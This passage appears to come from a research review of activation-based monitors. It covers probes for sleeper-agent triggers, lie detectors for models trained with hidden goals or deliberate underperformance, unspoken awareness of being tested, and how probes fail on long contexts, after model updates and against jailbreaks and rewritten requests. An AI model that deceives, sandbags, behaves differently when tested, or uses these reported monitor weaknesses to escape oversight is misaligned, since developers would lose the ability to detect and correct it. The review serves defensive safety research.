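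d = h("no") − h("yes")

score = d·h(prompt)

The score uses the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code. It separated the prompts that would produce flawed code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. The two texts mention neither code nor dates, so the developer needed no examples of the trigger or of the bad behaviour, which a company that suspects a hidden trigger usually doesn't have.

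The same method found no separation in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training. In the sleeper agent, questions unrelated to code got low scores even when the year was 2024, so the probe was detecting more than the date.

Less reassuringly, the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and directions based on ordinary factual questions reached 0.987. These directions worked because the trigger changed the activations unusually strongly. In some middle layers, the trigger was the largest source of variation in activations among coding questions. The researchers warn that the training used to insert the trigger may have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have such an obvious signal.

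A text monitor given the trigger would have scored perfectly by flagging coding questions with the year 2024. The probe's advantage was that its developer didn't need to know the trigger.

### Was the model lying?

It isn't clear that a sleeper agent deceives anyone in the relevant sense. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares such cases with a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out. The dog may be planning to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining leads to playing in the garden. The owner could test this by being clearly sceptical and seeing whether the dog gives up. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by changing the evidence it has about its audience.

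Smith and colleagues describe two further ambiguities. A model told to play a dishonest character may be following an instruction without intent to mislead. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true, so an answer that contradicts its earlier one may be sincere.

Wrong labels can make a bad detector look better than a good one. Suppose researchers label 100 answers as lies because the prompts encouraged lying, but the model believed 30 of them. A perfect lie detector would flag only the other 70, so its measured recall would be 70%. A probe that only detects whether the prompt encourages lying would flag all 100, so its measured recall would be 100%.

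*Telling FIBS* avoids the question of intent by looking only for statements that the model believes to be false. It accepts three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- Context: the transcript clearly states the fact.
- Neutral questioning: the model answers differently once the researchers remove the pressure to lie.
- Training: the model could have done well in training only by learning the fact.

Smith and colleagues think this narrower target is useful but expect similar problems, because researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

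### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Much of the early evidence comes from models that researchers told to lie. In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of prompts that called for honest and dishonest behaviour. They reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found an error in the published code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, recall was 73%.

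Cooney and colleagues also asked whether such detectors work on lies a model learned in training. They examined seven existing families of models built for this kind of research and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said, so they trained 13 of their own. One kind acts on the belief that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Its written reasoning mentions both the belief and the decision to deny it.

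Each detector's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5. On lies told on instruction, three detectors based on activations or on the model's output probabilities had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On lies from training, the two older detectors fell to about 0.5, and the third, a new probe that reads activations after a follow-up question, fell to 0.65. A language model that read the watched model's chain of thought scored 0.82.

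This text monitor had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used the written reasoning to verify the models' beliefs. The models revealed their secrets in their reasoning but not in their answers. If a model kept a secret out of both, the text monitor would do worse, but the researchers would also lose their evidence that the model was lying.

*Telling FIBS* reports much better results on some of the same models. It trained its probes on about 153,000 transcripts of 28 kinds, nearly all written by other models. The most flexible probe combines activations from many tokens and six layers. The tests covered seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one new one. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately does badly at mathematics.

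The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on a threshold. If a probe's scores all rise on a new model, it can flag every honest answer at the old threshold and still have a high AUROC. *Telling FIBS* also used only clear cases, keeping lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that the monitor hadn't flagged.

The result for the mathematics model improved to 0.93 when the transcript included an example of the model deliberately doing badly. *Telling FIBS* suggests that the model didn't believe it had the hidden goal until it saw the example. But the example also makes the model's denial contradict the transcript, and the probe had learned to detect such contradictions.

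The new model recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, to anyone who asks about renting GPUs, but only if the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers, at a false-positive rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free-tier users. The model may not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free-tier users. An auditor who questioned it as one would therefore learn very little, even with full access to its activations.

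### What access to activations adds

Researchers can measure the value of activations by giving a monitor the text alone, then giving the same monitor the text with a probe's scores. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack et al., 2025) calls the gain in detection the black-to-white performance boost, and reports weak but encouraging boosts from the probes available at the time.

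*Telling FIBS* includes a demanding comparison that needs no activations. After the model's answer, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and computed

self-report = log P("No") − log P("Yes")

from the model's probabilities for its next word. A model can reply "yes" after both an honest answer and a lie and still give itself away. If the probability of "no" is 0.1% after honest answers but 5% after lies, the written reply is almost always the same, but the score separates them.

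Across the eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.913 for self-report and 0.908 for the most flexible probe. So the probe added nothing on average, although the company still needed the model's output probabilities, because a text monitor given only the word "yes" would have missed the signal.

Self-report also did well when the researchers pressed models to change an answer. They chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to a different option. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, both self-report and the flexible probe were nearly perfect at telling whether the final answer matched the original one. The probe did better than self-report on some other models, including the smallest Qwen.

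A third experiment used questions on which Chinese models often repeat their government's position. Probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned the labels by reading the answers. The probes therefore have an advantage here only if every available text monitor is censored in the same way, which is the situation the researchers had in mind.

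In the study's largest test, on sabotage, the researchers told agents to carry out a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. The gap was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen model, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than Kimi K3 did.

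However, the text monitors saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt. The agent's instructions described the side task, so its activations could carry information the text monitors never received. The researchers left out the reasoning because they expect future models' reasoning to be less informative. For a company that can read both the reasoning and the system prompt, the comparison is little evidence of what activations would add.

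### From an activation to a description

A probe can only answer a question that its developer thought to ask. A natural language autoencoder instead produces a written description of an activation, without labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one in repeated steps:

1. Activation: they take the vector h for one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. Description: a copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives h in place of one token in a fixed prompt. It writes a few short paragraphs, z.
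3. Reconstruction: a second copy, cut off at the same layer, reads only z and produces a vector ĥ.
4. Correction: the training procedure adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that led to a small error more likely.

They measure success by the share of variance explained:

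1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* reports that early in training the descriptions are uninformative and the reconstructions very inaccurate, and that both improve with training. The fully trained autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

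The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers began to write garbled text while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text up to each token. To check whether the descriptions carried information in a private code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

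The descriptions still contain many false details. For a text about Korean history, a description correctly gave the subject but named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme or recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. People can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model was considering that way.

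Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing 50 activations requires generating about 25,000 tokens with a model as large as the one being monitored. The method therefore suits investigations and checks on samples better than continuous monitoring.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than in ordinary use. Developers usually notice that the model has recognised a test only if it says so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken signs of this recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the model as aware of the test if any of the 50 descriptions referred to one.

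Awareness by this measure exceeded 5% on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. The researchers chose 5% because the method had flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. But with so few sessions, the true rate in ordinary use could be as high as 14%, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness.

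The method also missed test awareness that the model had stated in its response. In a scenario that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the model openly mentioned a test in more responses than the descriptions flagged. Even the descriptions for tokens next to the remark often showed no sign of it.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers made changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the measure rose or fell as expected.

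| Change | Result | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests compared with ordinary use | Generally higher on tests | The two kinds of text look different |
| Prompts rewritten to resemble real requests, on 11 evaluations | Equal or lower on all 11, some differences within noise | The rewriting also changed the text |
| A "this is a test" vector added to or subtracted from the activations, on six evaluations | Rose when added and fell when subtracted, on all six | The verbalizer reads the activations that the researchers changed |

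The vector was the activations for a prompt that mentioned testing minus those for an ordinary prompt. The three results make it likely that the descriptions reflect something related to testing, but they don't establish that the model itself had concluded it was being tested. A description such as "GPQA-style", which refers to a well-known science benchmark, might only reflect the question's format. A text monitor could detect that format too, and the study doesn't report how often one would have classified the same transcripts as tests.

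Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model whether the transcript came from an evaluation might work as well. They prefer descriptions because the question could prompt the model to combine clues it hadn't combined while answering, and because a deceptive model might not reply honestly.

### Does the description come from the activations?

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so it might recover the original text from the activation and then report its own conclusions about that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested this possibility on two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a copy of the model without training the copy further. LIT trains the copy further and gives it the activations of all tokens.

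A typical question was about the currency of a country named in the input. With Llama-3.1-8B, LIT answered 64% correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when it received only the plain text. Ministral-8B scored higher with plain text than with either method. These questions therefore can't show that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the input.

Li and colleagues then trained the watched model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. The verbalizer had never seen these facts, so it could get them only from the activations. For people with invented names and attributes, both methods, LIT and Patchscopes, scored zero. After the researchers taught the verbalizer a larger set of such facts, LIT averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35%. But when only the verbalizer had learned the facts, they averaged 27% and 37%, so what the watched model knew made no visible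 difference. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

Li and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders, which learn from many more activations, but the objection applies to them too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an autoencoder to an AI agent that was auditing a model with a hidden motive. The model had learned from fictional research papers that the system grading it had certain biases, and it exploited them. Without access to the training data, the agent could discover this with the autoencoder but not reliably with other tools, so in this case activation access did improve the same investigator's results. But *Telling FIBS* notes that tools of this kind gave another auditing agent no measurable benefit.

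The verbalizer in this audit began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its descriptions might have come from its own memory of the biases rather than from the activations. This hardly matters for the audit, because the copy's memory is also evidence of what the model learned. It matters more for monitoring, which aims to identify what the model was considering at a particular moment. One result points to the activations as a source. Descriptions from autoencoders that read a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that the grading system was biased, so the description depended on which activations the verbalizer received.

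Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and plans to use them to check future models for unspoken test awareness. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Lindsey points out that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

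### How to test for unspoken awareness

A convincing experiment needs labels that don't come from reading the transcript. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model on made-up company documents. Copy A learns that support tickets whose numbers start with 7 are tests and those starting with 4 are real. Copy B learns the reverse. Both then answer the same tickets.

| Ticket number | Copy A | Copy B |
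|---|---|---|
| Starts with 7 | Believes it is a test | Believes it is real |
| Starts with 4 | Believes it is real | Believes it is a test |

The label can be determined only from the ticket and the copy's identity together, so a probe cannot score well just by identifying which copy produced the activations. The developer should also confirm what each copy believes in separate sessions, for instance by asking it to set aside the test tickets.

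The text monitor should receive the complete transcript, including the reasoning, but not the name of the copy that wrote it. If the copies write nothing that reflects their beliefs, the monitor will score about 50%, which is chance. If it scores 70%, the text contains clues to those beliefs, and the probe has to beat that score. The developer should also test self-report, since it did as well as the probes on hidden goals.

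The last part of the test is to change the activations and see whether behaviour changes. Suppose the copies double-check their work on 80% of the tickets they believe to be tests and 50% of the others. If the probe has found the belief that drives this difference, removing the probe's direction from the activations on the tickets they believe to be tests should lower the rate from 80% towards 50%. Removing a random direction of the same size should have little effect.

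This step can fail even when a probe works well. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that a model may represent a fact in readable form without that fact affecting its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found a strong signal in open models for whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use, but adding that signal's direction at a single layer barely changed the behaviour of three models. The study concludes that an effective change has to involve several layers, so a failed attempt at one layer doesn't prove that the signal has no effect on behaviour.

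Editing activations has changed behaviour in other experiments. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), adding a test-related direction to models' activations made them mention being tested more often, though the effect varied in size between models. Strong changes could also damage the model, and Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a model's belief by editing a text description of one of its activations. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description of the activation at one token, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations at that token. The model gave odd numbers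 more often than when the researchers added a random vector. The edit didn't specify which kind of number to choose, so the description had probably captured something that the model used in deciding. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the experiment didn't seem to work on the public version of the model.

A monitor can use a signal that has no effect on behaviour, as long as the two keep occurring together. But the developer has less reason to expect such a signal to remain reliable when the inputs change.

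## Do activation monitors hold up under changed inputs and attack?

Activation monitors can keep working when users switch to another language, but some miss nearly every attack hidden in a very long document. Many also get worse after a developer fine-tunes the model they monitor. When attackers reworded their requests, probes did better than text monitors in some tests and worse in others.

Activation monitors may be harder to evade with disguised requests than monitors that rely on particular words. Someone who wants a phishing email can ask for it in Mandarin, wrap the request in a story or write it in code, and any of these may get past a word-based monitor. But the watched model still has to understand the request to give useful help, so its activations may represent the request much as they would if it were stated plainly.

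This argument is strongest when the watched model can read something that the text monitor can't. Kramár and colleagues cite research in which probes defended better than language models against attacks written in cipher. A text monitor as capable as the watched model can often read the disguised text too, so the probe may have no advantage.

A probe could fail on changed inputs because it may not rely on the part of the activations that represents harm. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. The second is +3 for a question and −3 for an instruction. In the training data, every harmful request is a question and every harmless one is an instruction. Training that starts from zero changes each weight in proportion to the size of its entry, so the weights might end up as 1 and 3. The probe then gives harmful training examples a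 score of 1×1 + 3×3 = 10 and harmless ones −10. But it gives a harmful instruction 1×1 − 3×3 = −8 and a harmless question +8. The probe misclassifies both, although the first entry still identifies harm perfectly.

Wang and colleagues' probe that flagged more harmless prompts than harmful ones may have failed this way. A large prompted model is less prone to this problem because it uses general knowledge about harm instead of learning the distinction from a few thousand examples. A text classifier fine-tuned on the same lopsided data could learn the same mistake.

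### What to hold fixed

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a monitor was trained on and the data it receives in use. Several kinds matter for monitors, and each needs its own test because a probe can work under one and fail under another.

| What changes | What to hold fixed | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Topic or language | The probe, its threshold and the definition of harm | Recall and false-positive rate on each new set |
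| Length of the context | The probe, its threshold and the harmful request itself | Both rates at each length |
| Version of the watched model | The probe, its threshold and the test conversations | Both rates before and after the update, and after any repair |
| Users who adapt | The threshold, the number of attempts, what the attacker can observe, and the requirement that the answer is still harmful | Share of harmful tasks completed without an alert |

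A text monitor should take the same tests, because a shift may make the task harder for every monitor.

The threshold has to stay fixed because, as with lie detectors on new models, all of a probe's scores can shift together without changing its AUROC. If the scores all fall below the threshold in another language, the probe catches nothing. Resetting the threshold would fix this, but a company won't reset it if nobody notices the shift, so a developer should report recall both before and after a reset.

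### New topics and languages

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor built from English examples works in Spanish and Mandarin. A small recurrent network uses the outputs of the attention operation in several layers to detect 23 simple elements, such as making a threat or discussing taxes, rather than learning "scam" as a single label. Written rules then combine these elements. The rule for a tax scam, for example, raises an alert if both a threat and taxation appear anywhere in the conversation.

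To collect activations for an element, the researchers gave the model short English texts and told it to think about that element while revising them. They then tested four kinds of misuse in three languages, using the open model Mistral-7B. The table shows recall, and the false-positive rate never exceeded 2%.

| Misuse | English | Spanish | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 100% | 95% | 94% |
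| Phishing | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| Reinforcing delusions | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Tax scams | 86% | 97% | 98% |

Average recall was 93% in English, 96% in Spanish and 92% in Mandarin, which is good evidence that the elements don't depend on English words. It is weaker evidence that activation monitors outperform text monitors, because the language test didn't include a text monitor and a capable language model can read Spanish and Mandarin too. Both languages are common in training data. A language that the monitored model barely understands would be a harder test, though the model might be less useful to an attacker who wrote in it.

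The system handled a change of topic worse than a change of language. Its false alarm rate stayed within the 2% limit on harmless conversations that GPT-4.1 wrote to resemble each kind of misuse. It flagged 8.8% of the conversations in UltraChat, a general collection, and 0.8% of those in a second collection, DialogueSum. If those figures count alerts from all nine of the study's rules, part of the rise on UltraChat comes from running more rules at once. A service with a million conversations like UltraChat's would still get 88,000 false alerts.

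Rozenfeld and colleagues also compared their system with GPT-4 as a text monitor. The two performed about equally well on plain conversations. When the researchers diluted the harmful content with harmless chatter, GPT-4's recall fell to 12% for delusions and 15% for election propaganda, while the activation monitor's recall stayed above 85% in every category.

The rules may explain much of this gap. They fire if the relevant elements appear anywhere, so extra chatter can't cancel an alert. A text monitor that checked each turn separately might have similar protection. Another of the researchers' tests used conversations containing text meant to override the monitor's instructions. A probe has an advantage over a prompted model here because it has no written instructions to override, but neither does a fine-tuned text classifier. None of these tests involved an attacker trying to get past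 the activation monitor, which the researchers leave to future work.

### False alarms on ordinary coding

Most of the sessions a cyber misuse monitor checks will be legitimate programming. Alfano and colleagues tested their monitors on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions. The table gives the share flagged at each setting. They set the thresholds using the validation sessions, which were much harder to tell from misuse than the SWE-chat sessions.

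| Monitor | 5% setting | 1% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 0.56% | 0.09% |
| Probe scoring each token separately | 0.65% | 0.03% |
| Attention probe | 1.62% | 0.06% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.09% | 0.00% |

At the 5% setting, the differences between Iris Cyber Probe and the text monitors are too large to be due to chance. In a million such sessions, the probe would raise about 5,600 false alerts and DeepSeek about 900. Part of the gap may exist because only the probe scored every token. The longest session had 1.02 million tokens, which gave the probe that many chances to raise a false alarm.

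The false-positive rate also varied by text source within the main test set. With a target rate of 5%, Iris Cyber Probe flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions from the automated attacker, 6.9% from real use, and 9.6% and 19.3% from two outside vendors, though the last figure has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points. The probe's training data included all four sources, so training on a source doesn't guarantee the intended false-positive rate on it. A company should therefore measure false positives separately for each product that uses a probe.

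### Longer contexts

Kramár and colleagues give the clearest example of a change in inputs that breaks ordinary probes. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts about a million tokens. The training set had only 3,175 prompts, and its attacks were short requests (under 10,000 tokens) or brief conversations. For the test, they inserted harmful requests before, after or between large collections of code.

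The standard probes missed most long attacks. A linear probe that averages over tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, and an attention probe missed 10% and 88%.

The cause is dilution. A 200-token request makes up only about 0.02% of a 900,000-token prompt. For the request to get half of an attention probe's weight, each of its tokens would need about 4,500 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a 400-token prompt, equal weights are enough, so training on short prompts does little to teach a probe such extreme weights.

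Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring token avoids dilution, but false alarms become more likely as the prompt gets longer, as they do for any monitor that checks a session many times. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance of triggering an alert.

The researchers tried several designs between these extremes. In each, a small neural network first processes every token's activations. MultiMax then scores each token in several ways, takes the highest token score for each way, and adds these scores up. The rolling attention probe takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Like a rolling mean, this probe resists both dilution and stray tokens.

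They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best. It tried about 2,500 designs, starting from an attention probe, and found solutions similar to MultiMax on its own.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
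| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The rolling attention probe missed half as many long-context attacks as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash monitor, but raised somewhat more false alarms. Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed more than half of these attacks, which shows that text monitors can also fail on long contexts.

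Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling attention probe for their further experiments partly because of its results on these test sets, so its figures may slightly overstate its performance. But the improvement from 88% to 3% is far too large to come from this selection.

A summary score would hide most of the attention probe's failure on long attacks. The researchers set thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as a missed attack. By the same kind of average, the attention probe had a test error of 3.5% and the rolling attention probe 2.6%, even though the attention probe missed nearly nine out of ten long attacks.

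### Training on varied data

The attention probe could also handle long prompts if its training data included them. Training on long prompts also reduced the share of missed multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and turns harmful, from 36% to 29%. Part of this gain may come from the probe flagging more prompts in general, because false alarms on short ordinary prompts rose from 0.3% to 0.6%.

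Training on long prompts took 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones. The activations for a million tokens use so much memory that the researchers couldn't load the whole training set at once. A search through thousands of designs, like AlphaEvolve's, would have needed far more resources. The rolling attention probe got a similar overall result when trained only on short examples.

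The rolling attention probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its training data contained only 41 such attacks, and its ten-token window may be too short to show that a conversation has gradually become harmful. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data. Alfano and colleagues used both, training a recurrent probe called Iris Cyber Probe on sessions of up to 221,000 tokens. In their recorded attacks, every monitor got worse as the text before the passage got longer, but Iris Cyber Probe had the highest estimated score at every length. Few sessions went beyond 128,000 tokens, so the result for the longest contexts is uncertain.

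A probe's performance also depends partly on its random starting point. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. For the attention probe, that version had a weighted test error of 3.5%. The lowest test error among the 100 was 1.8%, but a developer couldn't have identified that version without the test data. Validation results are therefore a poor guide to which version will cope with new conditions, unless the validation data contain those conditions.

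### A new version of the watched model

A probe can also fail when the inputs stay the same but the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes on the new activations. The 2,520 comparisons cover four labels, six layers and twelve kinds of update.

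The two main kinds of update were fine-tuning and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Quantisation caused a large drop in AUROC (at least 0.05) in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning caused one in 43% to 54%. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan counts as no longer usable. No probe fell that far after quantisation.

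The effect also depended on the label. The table combines all the updates, and its last column gives the median change in recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Cases with a large drop | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | −10 points |
| High-stakes requests | 0.98 | 21% | −12 points |
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57% | −7 points |
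| Unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them | 0.99 | 8% | −3 points |

For high-stakes requests, the median loss in AUROC was 0.014, but the median loss in recall was 12 percentage points. A company that checked only AUROC after an update might therefore miss the drop in recall. The recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless examples, so a 1% false-positive rate allows only one false alarm.

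Duan trained new probes on the updated models and recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning usually moved the useful direction in the activations without removing it. Duan could also repair the old probes without labels by realigning the new activations with the old ones. Of the 216 cases tested, 111 needed repair, and this method worked in all of them. The company still needs labelled examples to confirm that a repair has worked, but it can reuse its old ones.

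These results cover modest updates to small models. A different model needs a new probe, but developers can reuse the same examples to build it. Rozenfeld and colleagues built detectors for four models from the same English texts. A separate text monitor has a clear advantage when the watched model is updated, because the monitor's own weights stay the same. The developer should still retest the monitor in case the new version writes differently.

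### Early claims about attacks

*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, found that simple activation probes were competitive with strong text classifiers on ordinary data and "more robust to adversarial pressure across all levels of access". It also found that the two kinds of monitor made uncorrelated errors, and recommended using both.

Later tests support only part of the claim. Kramár and colleagues tested monitors on two sets of disguised cyber requests. They made the first by applying known jailbreaks to harmful prompts, and the second by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each harmful request as part of a story. The table shows the share of attacks that each monitor missed.

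| Monitor | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 70% | 48% |
| Attention probe | 2% | 43% |
| Rolling attention probe | 2% | 42% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 11% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 9% | 21% |

Two of the probes did better than every text monitor against known jailbreaks, but the simplest probe did far worse. The rolling attention probe missed twice as many of the rewritten requests as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and with 431 requests in the test, that gap isn't due to chance. Neither monitor had a clearly better false-positive rate. The probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and Flash flagged 0.3%, but on harmless security questions the probe flagged 7% and Flash 14%.

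The watched model evidently understood the rewritten requests, because the test included only those that still obtained harmful help. A second model compared each answer with one from a version of Gemini without safety training, and a rewritten request counted only if its answer was at least as harmful. Without this check, the test could have penalized monitors for correctly letting through requests that the rewriting had made harmless. So the argument for robustness doesn't hold in general, because a probe on a model's activations can miss the harm in a request even when the model understands the request well enough to answer it.

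The attacker in this test adapted very little, although the researchers call the test adaptive red teaming. They first built a system that made ten attempts in a row, with feedback after each on whether it had got past the monitor. It did no better than ten independent first attempts, so they used a single attempt for the main results. All the monitors also received the same rewritten requests, so the results don't show how any of them would do against someone who had studied that particular monitor.

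Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite recent work arguing that doing so may be impossible. Their findings still informed the cyber-misuse probes that Google uses in its public Gemini products. A probe can be useful even if some determined attackers get past it, especially if a text monitor rechecks the uncertain cases. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower estimated error than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide. The review *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* notes that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use systems in which a probe runs first, and it describes probes as having reached "production-ready jailbreak robustness". That description is too generous for the Gemini probes, since the rolling attention probe missed 42% of the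 rewritten requests.

### Recorded attacks and live attackers

Alfano and colleagues tested Iris Cyber Probe on attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had attacked Beam before the probe was in place, adapting its approach to Beam's responses. The researchers then replayed the successful attacks and checked whether the probe raised an alert by the end of each harmful response.

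Without the probe, 8.27% of Shade's attempts succeeded. With the probe at its 5% setting, 0.56% succeeded without an alert, so the probe flagged about 93% of the successful attacks. The threshold was chosen earlier on other data, so this is a good test of whether the probe detects attacks from a new source.

The result looks less reassuring if we count harmful behaviours instead of attempts. Shade tried to get Beam to carry out 88 harmful behaviours and succeeded at least once with 77 of them. After the replay, 16 of those 77 still had at least one success that the probe hadn't flagged. A criminal who needs only one working attack would care more about those 16 than about the average attempt.

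An attacker can overcome a low success rate by trying repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 0.56% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 43% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and some tasks are much harder than others, but a success rate is still hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker gets. In a separate test without the probe, Alfano and colleagues' own automated attacker got Beam to carry out half of 100 harmful tasks within 30 queries per task, and 84% within 256. An older attack method needed 131 queries per task to reach half.

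Shade also received no feedback from the probe, so it had no reason to avoid what the probe detects and couldn't learn from being blocked. The 0.56% is therefore an estimate of the share of existing attacks that would get through when a company first turned on the probe. A live attacker might do considerably better after a few weeks. OpenAI evaluates these two questions separately for its internal monitors, using recorded incidents and simulated attacks for one part and red-teaming for another.

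A fair test of the 2024 claim would have the same attackers target two copies of a system, one with an activation monitor and one with a text monitor. Both monitors would have the same false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, and the attackers would get the same number of attempts and the same feedback against each, such as whether the system blocked a request. The researchers would plot the share of harmful tasks completed without an alert against the number of attempts. If the activation monitor's curve started lower but rose faster, that monitor would be better at stopping casual misuse and worse at stopping persistent attackers.

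All of these attacks come from users. It is still an open question whether activation monitors would hold up if the monitored model itself tried to evade them.
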